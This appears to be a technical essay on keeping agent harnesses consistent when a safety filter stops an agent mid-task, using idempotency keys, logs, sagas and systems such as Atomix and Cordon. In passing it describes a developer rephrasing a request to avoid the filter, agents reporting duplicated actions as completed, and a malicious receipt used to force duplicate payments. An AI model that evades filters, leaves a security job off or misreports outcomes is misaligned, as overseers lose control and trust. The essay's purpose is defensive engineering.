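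When the list is emptied in a chat, the user loses some context. In the session clean-up, the list may contain the only record that the agent paused the security job. A new agent that receives the original request would pause the job again, find few or no expired sessions to delete, and resume the job. But if the developer rephrases the request to avoid the filter and leaves out the security job, the new agent has no reason to check the job, and it stays off.

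Removing a single turn is less drastic, but the text that triggered the filter may be the tool result confirming that the job is off. The developer would then delete the message that the next model most needs.

*Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) tests how much an accurate record helps. The researchers froze agents mid-task, changed either the history or the database, and let another model continue, which resembles a handover to a fallback model.

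In the first experiment, an agent filling in a grid, such as a weekly plan, had saved a wrong value. The researchers used 319 such states and measured how many of the next few unfinished entries were correct at the end. The share was 66% with a note that pointed out the error and gave the correct value, against 51% with an empty note of the same length. When the researchers rewrote the history so that the agent seemed to have saved the correct value, the share fell from 50% to 44%. The agent could see the correct value in both cases, but in the rewritten history the entry looked finished when it still needed fixing.

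The second experiment used AppWorld. The researchers froze the agent just after it changed a database, and varied both whether the change was really in the database and whether the history reported success. The table gives the share of tasks that GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 then completed.

| | History reports success | History reports failure |
|---|---|---|
| The change is in the database | 49% | 38% |
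| The change is missing | 28% | 45% |

In each row, the models did better with the true report. The most harmful error was reporting success for a change that had never happened, which lowered the result by 17 points. Both models benefited from a true report, and in a wider test the benefit was statistically clear in six of the eight models.

Neither experiment erased the agent's history, as a reset does. In the closest case, the database contained a change that, according to the history, had not happened, and the models scored 11 points lower. Pakhomov and colleagues also describe earlier work by Gumaan that deleted a failed step and let the agent start again from a clean context. The agent then repeated the failed call more often than under any other condition, and did not complete more tasks. Those models were tiny by current standards, so a modern agent may do better.

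### A log outside the conversation

Both needs can be met if the record of actions doesn't live in the conversation. The harness keeps its own log, and the developer can then delete as many messages as the filter requires. For the session clean-up, the log might look like this when the stop comes after the deletion:

| Time | Action | Confirmed result | Still to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 02:14:05 | Pause security job | Paused | Resume the job |
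| 02:14:09 | Delete customer 42's expired sessions | 310 rows deleted | Email the customer |

The harness has to write the log, because a model stopped by a filter has no chance to save anything. *Quine* (2026) describes agents that store their own progress in files or system variables and then restart the same task with an empty context. This suits an agent that is running out of context and can choose when to restart, but a filter stops an agent without warning.

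The harness should record an intended action before sending it, and record the result only after the executor confirms it. If it logged "resumed" as soon as it sent the call, and the call then failed, the log would contain a false success. Recording a false success was the most damaging error in the AppWorld experiment, and here it would hide the fact that a security job is still off.

Even a confirmed result shows only that a call worked, and the call may have been a mistake. In 393 of the 1,074 grid-task runs that agents declared finished, the grid held a wrong value that the agent's own history had confirmed as saved. The log can also go out of date if an administrator notices the paused job and turns it on by hand. Whoever continues the task should therefore check the current state before acting on the log. Trofimov and Novikov likewise consider a list of past calls insufficient, because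 it can't prevent a wrong purchase that the agent hasn't made before.

The full commands can stay in the log for people to inspect, but they may trigger the filter again if the harness pastes them into the next model's conversation. A plain sentence such as "the security job is paused and must be resumed" is less likely to trigger it. This sentence also resembles the note that helped in the grid experiment, which included both the error and the correction.

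The "Still to do" column needs the most thought from the developer because it lists two kinds of work. Sending the email would continue the task that the filter stopped, which nobody should do if the filter was right. Resuming the security job only restores a protection. A harness that handles the two separately can resume that job with a fixed command, without any output from a model.

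## How can a retry avoid acting twice?

Suppose the session clean-up has reached its last step. The agent writes a complete tool call to email customer 42, and the harness passes it to the mail service. Before the service replies, a monitor ends the conversation and the harness shuts down. The log shows that the harness sent the call but contains no confirmed result.

The request may have got lost, so that no email was sent. The mail service may have sent the email, with only the confirmation missing. Or the email may still be in a queue and go out in two minutes. The log looks the same in all three cases. If a fallback model sends the email again, the customer may get two, and if it doesn't, the customer may get none.

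This uncertainty affects only commands that have left the harness. A cut-off command that the harness rejected has done nothing, but a retry will probably trigger the filter again. Repeating a command that has already been sent can do harm even if no filter blocks it, for example by sending an embarrassing second email or losing money on a second payment.

### Setting, adding and sending

AWS's *REL04-BP04 Make mutating operations idempotent*, a page of engineering advice, distinguishes three ways of carrying out an action:

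- *At most once*: the client sends one request and never repeats it, so the action may not happen at all.
- *At least once*: the client repeats the request until it gets a confirmation, so the action may happen several times.
- *Exactly once*: the action happens one time, however many requests arrive.

The customer wants exactly one email, which is the hardest of the three to guarantee. Networks can lose or duplicate messages, so systems usually send each message at least once and make repeats harmless.

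Commands that set a value are already safe to repeat. Pausing the security job five times has the same effect as pausing it once. Commands that add or send something do so again each time they run. Running "add $10 to customer 42's credit" twice adds $20, while running "set customer 42's credit to $10" twice leaves the credit at $10. A developer can sometimes replace an add command with a set command, but the agent then needs to know the current value, and another program may change that value before the agent sets the new one.

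Even a command that sets a value can do damage if a repeat arrives late. If a delayed copy of "pause the security job" reaches the system after the agent has resumed the job, the job is paused again. Idempotence makes it safe to repeat a command immediately, but not necessarily after other commands have run.

### How an idempotency key works

Nobody can turn an email or a card payment into the setting of a value, so the sender labels the request instead. The label is an idempotency key, and the receiver uses it to recognise a repeat. Jena and Dalal (2025), in *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field*, a draft internet standard, describe the procedure:

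1. The client, here the harness, creates a unique key, preferably a long random string, and sends it with the request.
2. If the key is new to the receiver, it carries out the request as usual.
3. If the same request arrives again after the first has finished, the receiver returns the earlier result and does nothing else.
4. If the repeat arrives while the first request is still running, the receiver returns a 409 error, and the client can try again later without changing anything.
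5. If the key arrives with different content, the receiver returns a 422 error, because a key belongs to one request only.

The harness should save the key before the first attempt, because if it crashes after sending an unsaved key, it can't send the same key again. The receiver stores the key with its response. AWS advises developers to do this together with the change itself, for example in one database transaction. Otherwise the receiver could crash after sending the email but before recording the key, and the retry would send a second email.

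Keys also expire. According to the payment company Stripe's documentation, *Idempotent requests*, Stripe can remove keys once they are at least 24 hours old, and it treats a request with a removed key as new. If a filter stops an agent on Friday night and somebody restarts it on Monday, the agent could pay twice even if it reuses the correct key.

Stripe stores failures as well as successes, so if the first request ended in a server error, every repeat with the same key returns that error. This prevents a second payment, but it may not show whether the first went through. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026) found the same limit by injecting faults into an agent system. When the researchers removed the step that checks unanswered calls with the receiving service, uncertain outcomes remained unresolved.

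### Looking before sending again

A service that doesn't accept keys may still let the harness look up whether an action took effect. Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, tested a wrapper around tool calls that does this:

1. It sends the call, with a key if the service accepts one.
2. If the response is a clear success or a clear failure, it reports that.
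3. If the response is ambiguous, such as a timeout, it waits briefly and checks the state of the system.
4. If the intended effect is there, it reports success. If the effect is missing, it sends the call again with the same key.
5. If the check is inconclusive, it tries again until it runs out of attempts, and then reports failure.

The check has to cover everything the command was meant to do. An invoice may exist in the database without its amount, so a check that looks only for the invoice would report success even though the command had only partly taken effect.

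With one retry allowed, as in the experiment, the published algorithm sends the second call and then reports failure without reading the response. A developer who copied it exactly could get a failure report for an email that went out, and might then send a third call.

The researchers gave Gemini Flash-Lite, one of Google's cheaper models, two simulated tasks. In the customer task, the agent had to create a customer record, activate it and send exactly one welcome message. In the invoice task, it had to update a row, create a matching record and mark it as recorded. At the highest of three fault levels, the simulator had a 35% chance of a timeout after sending, 25% of a delay before a change became visible, 15% of a partial change and 10% of a conflict with another change. Each combination of task, fault level and method had 25 runs, for a total of 300. The table gives the percentage of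 runs that succeeded and the percentage with a duplicate effect.

| Task and fault level | Success, retry at once | Success, check first | Duplicates, retry at once | Duplicates, check first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer, low | 92 | 100 | 20 | 0 |
| Customer, medium | 84 | 100 | 44 | 16 |
| Customer, high | 64 | 100 | 72 | 20 |
| Invoice, low | 100 | 100 | 32 | 0 |
| Invoice, medium | 96 | 96 | 52 | 16 |
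| Invoice, high | 96 | 100 | 76 | 20 |

The comparison favors the wrapper because the other agent had instructions to retry without checking and to leave out keys. In the customer task, the drop in duplicates is statistically clear only at the high fault level. That task required exactly one welcome message, yet every high-fault run with the wrapper counted as a success, including the 20% with a duplicate action. Either the duplicates were not welcome messages or the success measure missed them.

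A separate test on the customer task, at the medium fault level, compared three methods. Retrying at once led to about 58% success and 42% duplicates. Checking first and retrying only if necessary led to 72% success and 28% duplicates, while checking and never retrying led to 80% success and 20% duplicates. The difference between the last two is probably too small to rank them, but most of the benefit seems to come from the check. A harness that finds no trace of customer 42's email can therefore leave the second attempt to a person and still keep most of that benefit.

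### When the effect arrives after the check

A check finds only effects that are already visible, so a retry can still duplicate one that hasn't appeared yet. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) measured how often this happens, using 25,930 runs in a simulated company. The agents used six services, including mail, billing and software deployment, for tasks such as charging customers or announcing a release. In most runs, the simulator attached one of twelve faults to a chosen call. A hidden ledger recorded every effect, so the duplicate count didn't depend on the agents' reports.

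Li varied the model, the harness and the services' rules. In the standard version, only two of the eleven kinds of write that are unsafe to repeat accepted an idempotency key. Li chose that ratio rather than surveying real services, but suspects that many of them are worse.

The table shows the percentage of runs with a duplicate under three kinds of fault. In the first column, the action took effect, at least in part, but the agent received a timeout or an error. In the second, the agent received a timeout, and the service carried out the request 90 seconds after the agent sent it. In the third, the network delivered the request twice, and the agent saw an ordinary success.

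| Model | Already done | Still in progress | Delivered twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0 | 25 | 74 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0 | 46 | 74 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 65 | 74 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 68 | 74 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14 | 59 | 74 |
| Grok 4.7 | 11 | 72 | 75 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 21 | 71 | 75 |
| MAI-Code 1.1 Flash | 43 | 70 | 75 |
| GPT-4.1 | 83 | 84 | 85 |

The better models handle the first case well because they check whether the request took effect before they retry. This check fails when the request is still in progress, because the agent finds no effect and sends the request again, and then the original takes effect too. The agent also has no reason to check when the network delivers a request twice.

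Duplicates may be more common than this in ordinary use, because every task ended with a sentence asking for each action to happen exactly once. Without that sentence, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% for faults that a check could resolve, and from 58% to 71% for requests still in progress.

Duplicate rates were similar across harnesses, at 27% for GitHub's Copilot CLI, 29% for Hermes, 30% for OpenAI's Codex CLI and 26% for a minimal harness running the same models. But when a harness or library automatically retried failed calls before the model saw the error, the share of runs with exactly the right effects fell from 72% to 50%. Such retries are a common default in client software.

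Models duplicated more actions when a status check missed delayed effects than when they had no check. After faults in which the action had still taken effect, the six stronger models duplicated 28% of unsafe writes when they could read the current state and 31% when the reading lagged behind. With no way to check, they duplicated 13%, because they asked a human operator in 87% of those cases. That result depends on a generous simulation in which the operator could see the truth and answered within 15 minutes. It also comes from a single service, a social network with no list of recent posts.

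Li also proves that checking alone cannot solve the problem. Suppose the mail service accepts no keys and the email call has timed out. In one case the request is lost, and in the other it will take effect after a delay δ. Any agent that reliably finishes the task in the first case must resend the email by some time T. If δ is longer than T + λ, where λ is the lag before a new email becomes visible, the agent sees the same things in both cases until it resends. It therefore also resends in the second case, and the customer gets two emails.

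Waiting before checking whether a request took effect works if the service guarantees a maximum delay. When requests took effect after 90 seconds, waiting 120 seconds before checking produced exactly the right effects in 99% of runs. When the delay varied between 40 seconds and two hours, waiting an hour produced the right effects in only 84% of runs, and the average run took 50 minutes. When a harness layer attached an idempotency key to every write, 94% of runs had the right effects, and the average run took a minute and a half.

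A filter's stop probably resembles the case where the request is still in progress. A fallback model can take over within seconds, but in Li's simulation a sent email could take two minutes to appear in the Sent folder. A fallback model that checked immediately for customer 42's email might find nothing, even if the customer had already received it. If it then sent the email again, its final report might not mention the duplicate, since the agent reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs with a duplicate.

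When Li let every write accept a key, the models attached one in 98% of runs with a fault, and the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. Among retries of requests still in progress, none of the 432 with the original key caused a duplicate. The duplicates in this group came from 56 retries where the first attempt had no key, and from two where the model had changed the key, for example by adding "-retry1" to the end.

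### Retries in different words

An ordinary program can repeat a request by sending the same bytes again, but a language model usually writes the request anew, and the new version may differ.

*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can defeat duplicate detection. A user asks an agent to send $500 to Bob. The agent generates a random reference number and makes the transfer. It then contacts a receipt service that Bob controls, and the service's malformed response crashes the agent. The framework restores the agent to a checkpoint, a saved state from before the transfer. The agent makes the transfer again with a new reference number, so the bank treats it as a new payment and Bob receives $1,000 in total.

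The researchers tested this with a simulated bank and the open model Qwen3-32B. The agent made a duplicate transfer in all ten runs that restored a checkpoint and in none of the ten that didn't. None of the 12 agent frameworks they surveyed enforced exactly-once execution of tool calls. A receipt whose text sets off a safety filter might work as well for Bob as a crash, if the harness then restarts the agent from a checkpoint.

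After a filter stops a model, the retry may differ even more, because another model may write it or the developer may have rephrased the task. For example, the first model might write to customer 42, "We have deleted your expired sessions", and the fallback model might write, "Your session clean-up is complete". The table uses invented values to compare three ways to get a key for a mail service that accepts keys. A hash, like a checksum, changes with almost any change to the text.

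| Source of the key | First attempt | Retry | Emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of the email's text | `a41f` | `09c2` | 2 |
| The model | `cleanup-email` | `notify-customer-42` | 2 |
| The harness, stored with the step | `run-318-step-4` | `run-318-step-4` | 1 |

In the last row, the mail service may reject the retry with a 422 error because the text has changed. The customer still gets only one email, but a harness that responds to the error by creating a new key would send a second. It is safer for the harness to store the complete original request and resend it than to ask a model to write it again.

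Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues calculate their key from the agent's identifier, the type of action, the content and the approximate time. After a filter's stop, a new agent may have a different identifier, use different words or act later, and any one of these is enough to change the key. AWS also lists timestamps as a mistake in idempotency keys, but because clocks disagree and two clients may use the same time.

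A content key can also match too much. Trofimov and Novikov, whose AppWorld study found that recoveries often add damage, calculated that such a key would have matched every harmful write in 14 to 18 of their 30 confirmed harmful recoveries, depending on how strictly it compared the calls. But across all the confirmed cases, there were 30 runs in which it would also have matched writes that the task required. For example, an agent that has emptied a cart may need to add the same product again. Similarly, if customer 42 asks for another clean-up next month, an email with identical wording should still go out as a new email.

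Letting the model choose the key worked poorly in a small pilot by Trofimov and Novikov, who had gpt-oss-20b continue 17 interrupted runs. The model did harm in six runs when there were no keys, in five when a wrapper enforced the model's own keys, and in seven when the wrapper also blocked every call that tried to bypass it. The model mostly gave a repeated operation a new key, so the wrapper could not detect the repeat.

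Stronger models are better at reusing the original key when they retry, though not always reliable. In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) told models that a call had timed out and that a retry with the original key was safe. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra reused the key in every trial. So did GPT-5.6 Luna when the prompt showed only that key. When the prompt also contained an invalid key labelled "Candidate recovery key", Luna used the original key in only 10 of 40 trials, retried with the invalid key in 11, and left the matter unresolved in 19. An agent's history can easily contain keys from other operations, so similar confusion could happen in real work, although the study doesn't estimate how often.

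Zheng and colleagues propose a defence, also named ACRFence, that compares calls by intention rather than wording. A program between the agent and its tools logs every irreversible call. After a restore, a separate language model compares each new call with the log. The model ignores details that naturally change, such as reference numbers, and checks those that express the intention, such as the amount and the recipient. If the intention is the same, ACRFence returns the recorded result instead of running the call. If it differs, ACRFence blocks the call until the agent explicitly starts a new branch of work.

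In the example, the second transfer is also for $500 to Bob, so the agent would get the original receipt and Bob would be paid only once. The idea also fits the clean-up email, since both versions tell the same customer the same thing. But ACRFence has not been built yet. The model that compares the calls could make mistakes or be fooled by a deliberately misleading call, and if it wrongly treated two payments as one, someone would not get paid.

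### Where to create the key

*Stop Means Stop* (2026) describes two ways to get a key wrong. If each attempt gets a new key, the system no longer recognises repeats. If two different actions share a key, the system refuses the second, but at least the refusal is visible.

Each intended action therefore needs one key that stays the same across attempts and rewordings. The harness should create the key before the first attempt and store it with the complete request in the log outside the conversation. Li recommends that the harness keep one key per intended action and overwrite any new key the model supplies on a retry. Trofimov and Novikov cite a study named Rubicon, which also recommends that the system around the model control the key, after finding new keys in 29 of 66 recoveries.

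The harness still has to recognise when a call from the fallback model repeats an earlier action. This is easy if the task has fixed steps, but harder with most agents because they plan as they go. The harness can largely avoid the problem by getting a result for every unanswered call before another model takes over. For customer 42's email, it would repeat the stored request with the stored key, get the result and tell the next model that the customer has the email. If the filter might have been right to stop the task, a person should approve the repeat first.

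If the receiver ignores keys, none of this works, and the harness has to choose between sending a command at most once and at least once, depending on which mistake would do less harm. It should not repeat an email or a payment until a reliable check or a person has confirmed that the first attempt failed. Repeating the command that resumes the security job is harmless, but losing it leaves the system unwatched, so the harness should keep sending it until it gets a confirmation.

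## Can partial work be held back or undone?

When a filter stops an agent halfway through a task, the harness may be able to restore the earlier state instead of finishing the work. If it held the changes back, there is nothing to restore. Databases have used both methods for decades, and in 2026 several research groups built systems that try to do the same for agents.

### How a database undoes half a change

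A program can group several database changes into a transaction. It sends `BEGIN`, makes the changes and sends `COMMIT`. If it sends `ROLLBACK` instead, or its connection closes before the commit, the database discards every change made since `BEGIN`.

A crash is harder to handle because some of the changes may have reached the disk and others not, so databases keep a log. According to PostgreSQL's *Write-Ahead Logging (WAL)*, the database changes its data files only after it has written a description of the change to the log on permanent storage. The log also records each commit. After a crash, the database uses the log to redo changes missing from the data files and disregards any transaction without a commit entry.

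SQLite, a small database that keeps its data in a single file, also has a rollback mode that works the other way round. It copies the old contents to a journal file and then overwrites the database. According to lecture slides from UT Austin, deleting the journal commits the change. If the journal is still there after a crash, SQLite copies the old contents back. Even a change to thousands of rows is therefore either kept in full or undone in full, depending on whether the journal was deleted.

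Replacing a file works on the same principle. A program writes the new version to a temporary file in the same folder, then renames it to the old file's name. On Linux and macOS, the rename takes effect in one step, so other programs find either the complete old file or the complete new one. If the agent stops before the rename, the old file is intact and the temporary file is left behind. BitFun's policy is to save cut-off files, which risks overwriting a complete older version, and this method would remove that risk. But the harness has to delay the rename until the agent has finished the file, because renaming an incomplete file would still replace the old one.

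A harness can use database transactions in the same way. It opens a transaction before the agent's first query and commits it only when the task is finished. If a filter stops the agent, the harness closes the connection and the database undoes the uncommitted work without involving a model. This is probably the best protection for tasks that stay inside one database.

Whether partial work can be undone depends on the tool. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) tested a tool that lets agents change a SQLite database. The tool committed each update before it returned the result, so a later `ROLLBACK` had nothing to undo.

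The session clean-up doesn't fit into one transaction. The email is outside the database, and the pause works only if the security job can detect it. If the job's on/off setting is a row in the same database, the job normally can't read a change to it until the transaction commits. Committing the pause, deletion and resumption together would therefore leave the job running when the deleted rows disappear, causing the false alarm that the pause was meant to prevent.

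### Sagas

Long transactions also get in the way of other work. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, began with this problem. A long transaction holds on to database resources and delays the many short ones. They proposed splitting it into a chain of short transactions, each of which commits by itself and has a compensating transaction in case a later one fails. If the steps are T₁ to Tₙ and their compensations C₁, C₂ and so on, a saga can end in two ways:

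- All steps succeed: T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ.
- The chain stops after step j, and the compensations run in reverse order: T₁, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₁.

A saga lacks isolation, so other programs can see and use the result of T₁ long before the saga ends. C₁ can't change what they have already seen. *Saga Pattern*, from arc42, states that "already-observed intermediate states remain".

arc42 also distinguishes steps that have a compensation from the *pivot*, the step after which the saga has to run forward, and from the steps after the pivot, which the system repeats until they succeed. In the clean-up, the deletion is a natural pivot. If the agent stops before it, the harness resumes the security job and gives up. If the agent stops after it, the harness resumes the security job and sends the email. The resume command is part of both plans, so the harness can send it before anyone has decided which plan is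 right.

Running forward makes sense only if the filter was wrong to stop the agent. If the deletion really was an intruder's, the company will want the rows back. The developer can save a copy of the rows before deleting them, so that the deletion has a compensation too.

Somebody has to write these compensations in advance. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *UndoBench*, tested how agents recover when a call takes effect but the confirmation gets lost. Agents that simply retried recovered in 42.77% of the cases where they could do the task without the fault. With a local journal of their calls, they recovered in 43.89%. The journal did so little because the test gave it no compensations and no way to query the remote service, so it usually fell back on retrying. (The agents used two small Llama models, so the absolute rates are low by current standards.)

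Some systems let the model work out the compensation instead. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) warns that the model can hallucinate during this step. The model also may not be available for this step after a filter stops it.

### Three kinds of side effect

Whether the harness should undo an action or hold it back depends on what the action does.

| Side effect | Examples | After a stop |
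|---|---|---|
| Can be rolled back | A change to a private file, a database change before the commit | The harness restores the earlier state |
| Can only be compensated | A hotel booking, a card payment | The harness cancels or refunds, often at a cost |
| Can only be held back | An email, a public post | Nothing helps once it has gone out |

The borders between the classes are less clear than the table suggests. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) puts a sent email in the second class because the sender can follow it with a correction, while *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) puts it in the third. Both can be right, depending on the email. A second email fixes the mistake if the first told customer 42 too early that the work was complete, but it doesn't help if the first contained another customer's data.

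Waghmare and Sufi give a strict test for the first class. The harness must have a full record of the earlier state, the agent must be able to write it back without help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. Deleting expired sessions can pass if the harness saved a copy of the rows. The pause fails because switching the job back on restores the setting but doesn't cover the period when nobody was watching. A full compensation would also scan that period.

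An agent probably can't count on undoing partial work, because few tools seem to allow it. Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools that agents can use, of which 203 change something. Their draft labels describe 31 of those 203 as exactly restorable, 18 as compensable, 39 as hard to recover and 115 as irreversible. One of the two researchers then reviewed 150 tools, including all 31 labelled exactly restorable, and counted only two as restorable. These figures are rough, because the reviewer mostly approved ratings that an AI had proposed.

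Zhai and colleagues conclude that a better planner or model cannot remove the burden of an action that someone now has to compensate for. Only the developer can reduce it, by changing the tools or moving the irreversible steps to the end. The clean-up already sends its email last.

### Waiting until it is safe to commit

Atomix sits between the harness and the tools. For each tool, a developer writes an adapter, about 17 lines of code that name the resource a call affects and the class of its side effect. Atomix then handles each call according to its class:

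- *Reversible* effects, such as database changes and refundable bookings, happen immediately. If the transaction fails, Atomix runs their compensations in reverse order.
- *Bufferable* effects, such as writes to local files, wait in a staging area.
- *Irreversible* effects, such as emails, wait at a gate. The agent gets a message that the email is in the queue, and the email leaves only when the transaction commits.

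A transaction commits in two stages. The harness first seals it, which means that no further reads or effects may join it. Atomix then waits until no earlier conflicting work can still arrive. To check this, it numbers transactions in order (the numbers are called epochs) and keeps a counter for every resource, the *frontier*. The harness may raise the frontier of a resource to e only after every transaction on that resource with a number below e has finished. A transaction T with number e(T) can commit when

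frontier(r) ≥ e(T) for every resource r that T has read or changed.

Suppose the clean-up has number 9, and another agent with number 7 is also working on customer 42's sessions. The clean-up has to wait for number 7, but not for number 8, which is working on customer 17's sessions. If number 7 changes something that the clean-up has already read, Atomix aborts the clean-up and restarts it with fresh data.

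Mohammadi and colleagues tested Atomix on τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in a simulated shop, with GPT-4.1 as the agent. They injected five kinds of fault into the tool calls: a failure before the call ran, a failure after it had taken effect, a failed compensation, a duplicate delivery and a timeout. A run counted as clean if the agent completed the task and left no residue or duplicates. The table gives the percentage of clean runs, with 30 runs per cell (10 in the column without faults).

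| Method | No faults | 10% of calls fail | 30% of calls fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 60 | 73 | 57 |
| Restore a checkpoint and repeat | 60 | 63 | 53 |
| Saga | 60 | 37 | 7 |
| No protection | 50 | 27 | 0 |

The samples are small, and the difference between Atomix and the checkpoint method could be due to chance. Mohammadi and colleagues wrote their own simplified versions of the competing methods, so the table doesn't compare Atomix with commercial products.

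The email test shows a clearer difference between the methods. The researchers aborted 500 transactions that each contained an email, using five reasons for aborting, and counted the emails that were still sent. Atomix released none, the checkpoint method 200 and the saga 400, while a harness with no protection released all 500. In a control test with valid transactions, every method delivered all 500 emails. Two older techniques also released none of the aborted emails, but the researchers had to write longer code for each tool.

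The five kinds of fault did not include a filter's cut. In each of them, a tool call goes wrong and the agent can try again, whereas after a filter's cut the tools work but the model is unavailable. We can therefore learn little about filters from the clean runs in the table. The email result should apply better, because the gate holds an email back whatever the reason for the abort. Of the five abort reasons, a timeout and a veto by an outside check are the closest to a filter's cut. Atomix released no email in either case, while the saga released every email after a timeout.

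Atomix can also make things worse if the harness handles a filter's stop as a normal completion. The harness controls when a transaction is sealed, and a simple harness might seal it once all calls have returned. That condition is also met when a filter stops the agent right after it pauses the security job. Atomix would then commit a transaction that contains only the pause, and treat the paused job as final.

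Atomix doesn't check whether a transaction makes sense. In one test, it committed all 22 transactions that the researchers had deliberately made invalid. Developers can use a hook to add their own check before the commit, and with a suitable check Atomix committed none of the 22. For the clean-up, the check could confirm that the security job is running.

### Checking a whole task before it takes effect

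Cordon goes further and holds back nearly everything. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, treat a whole task as one transaction with three phases:

1. *Prepare.* The agent works on a shadow copy of its files. It can read its own changes, but nobody else sees them. Messages, network requests and other external effects go into an outbox.
2. *Validate.* Cordon checks all the changes and waiting effects together against the user's request, the agent's permissions and the company's policy.
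3. *Commit or abort.* Cordon either copies the approved changes to the real files and releases the outbox, or discards everything.

During the first phase, Cordon also records which results the agent derived from which. Suppose an agent reads a log that contains a secret key, summarises it and puts the summary into a message to colleagues. Each step looks harmless by itself, and a filter that searches the message for the key may find nothing, but Cordon's record connects the message to the key. Cordon is therefore partly a safety filter, and its rejections leave no half-finished work as long as every effect has gone through it.

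Chen and colleagues built 45 risky workflows, such as a clean-up command that deletes far too many files. An unprotected agent carried out the harmful action in all 45. Existing kinds of defence, each tested on the workflows designed for it, blocked 14, detected 5 too late and missed 26. Cordon blocked all 45, but the same group designed both Cordon and the workflows, so the perfect score is weaker evidence than an independent test would provide. On two sets of ordinary tasks, the agent did about as well with Cordon as without it (90.0% against 87.5% on one set, and 100% in both cases on the other).

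The rollback test used five scripted tasks in which an agent takes a wrong step, and each task was run three times. Cordon undid the step in a median of 4 milliseconds, left no trace in the files, and allowed the task to continue in all 15 runs. The `reset` command in Git, the version-control program that most programmers use, left a median of 73 differences, mainly because Git ignores files it isn't tracking, and none of the tasks could continue. Deleting those files as well allowed the task to continue in 12 of the 15 runs.

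These tests didn't involve a filter cutting off the model's output either. The paper includes an output filter only as a competing defence that scans outgoing text. The wrong steps were complete, so the tests don't show what happens when the model's text breaks off.

Cordon's rules for crashes suggest how it might handle a filter's cut. If the system crashes before any command has run, Cordon aborts the transaction. If it crashes while commands are running, a person has to review the case, because Cordon can't prove how far they got. If it crashes during the commit, Cordon compares the files with a list it wrote beforehand, then either completes the commit or rolls it back. A filter's cut should be easier to handle than a crash, since Cordon keeps running and still has its records.

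Using Cordon takes extra time and attention. With approval waits included and every request approved, the average workflow took 31.35 seconds, compared with 25.55 without Cordon. That mode needed 45 approvals for the 45 workflows. Ordinary tasks should need fewer, but an agent working overnight could wait much of the night for an approval.

### Committing one cycle at a time

A third design commits after every small stage of the work. Sun, Wang and Li (2026), in *Agentic Transaction*, restate for agents the four guarantees that databases offer, known as ACID:

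| Guarantee | In a database | For an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Atomicity | All changes happen or none do | Effects become visible only after every required step and check has succeeded; otherwise the system undoes or compensates what it can |
| Consistency | The result obeys the database's rules | The result fits the task and the evidence, even if the agent takes a different route each time |
| Isolation | Simultaneous transactions don't disturb each other | Agents working side by side, and failed attempts, don't contaminate each other's work |
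| Durability | Committed changes survive a crash | Results and the evidence for them survive outside the model's context |

The ACID-Agent system analyses data in cycles of exploring the data, running code and checking the result. If the check succeeds, the system adds the result to a workspace where it never overwrites anything. If the check fails, it discards the attempt, keeps it out of the agent's memory and retries at most twice.

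Part of the check measures whether the agent based its code on evidence. ACID-Agent calculates a model's confidence in a piece of text as exp((1/n) Σ log pᵢ), where pᵢ is the probability of the i-th of n tokens. It calculates this once with the exploration results in the context and once without them. If the two values differ little, the agent may have guessed, and the cycle starts again.

On KramaBench, a set of 104 data-analysis tasks, ACID-Agent scored 74.6% with the model Qwen3.5, and Claude Code scored 64.0% with the same model. With GLM-5.2, the lead was only 77.4% to 74.2%, at about five times the cost. On one group of tasks, the score fell from 90.0% to 78.3% when the researchers let failed attempts stay in the workspace and the memory, so leftovers from failed steps can mislead an agent.

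The failures in Sun and colleagues' experiment were the agent's own mistakes. The researchers injected no faults and did not test interruptions by a filter. All the tasks involved analysing files, so the results show that ACID-Agent can discard a bad calculation, but not that it can take back a booking or an email.

### The session clean-up, stopped after each step

The three designs would leave the session clean-up in different states. Under Atomix, the developer might declare the pause, the deletion and the resumption reversible and the email irreversible. Restoring a saved copy of the rows would compensate for the deletion. The table shows what happens if a filter stops the agent before the harness has sealed the transaction.

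| Stopped after | If the harness aborts | If the harness does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | The job is on again | The job stays off |
| Deletion | The rows are back and the job is on | The rows are gone and the job stays off |
| Resumption | The rows are back and the job is on | The rows are gone, the job is on, and the customer hears nothing |
| Email call | As above, and Atomix discards the email | As above, with the email still at the gate |

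The email never goes out too early, whichever column applies. The security job is safe only if the harness aborts. Atomix doesn't treat a filter's stop as a reason to abort, so the developer has to make the harness abort when a filter stops the agent.

The last two rows also show that aborting isn't always the best choice. After the job is resumed, only the email is left to send. To abort at that point, Atomix runs the compensations in reverse order, pausing the job again, restoring the rows and then switching the job back on. If restoring the rows fails, the abort could leave the job off. Sending the email would be simpler.

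Steps can also run in the wrong order if the developer picks the wrong class for an action. If the deletion is classed as bufferable, Atomix delays it until the commit, but still pauses and resumes the job immediately. The job is therefore running again when the rows disappear, and it raises the alarm.

Cordon would probably treat all four steps as external effects and keep them in the outbox. A stop after any of them would leave nothing to repair, because none would have taken effect yet. But the agent has to work without real results. It can't see that the deletion removes 48,000 rows instead of the expected 310, so the row count has to be checked at release. The outbox must also release the four effects in the right order, and a crash during the release could still leave the job turned off.

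ACID-Agent's approach suits this task least. If the pause were its own cycle and passed its check, the system would commit it, and a stop during the next cycle would leave the job paused. To avoid this, the developer would have to put the pause, the deletion and the resumption into a single cycle.

### Effects with the wrong label

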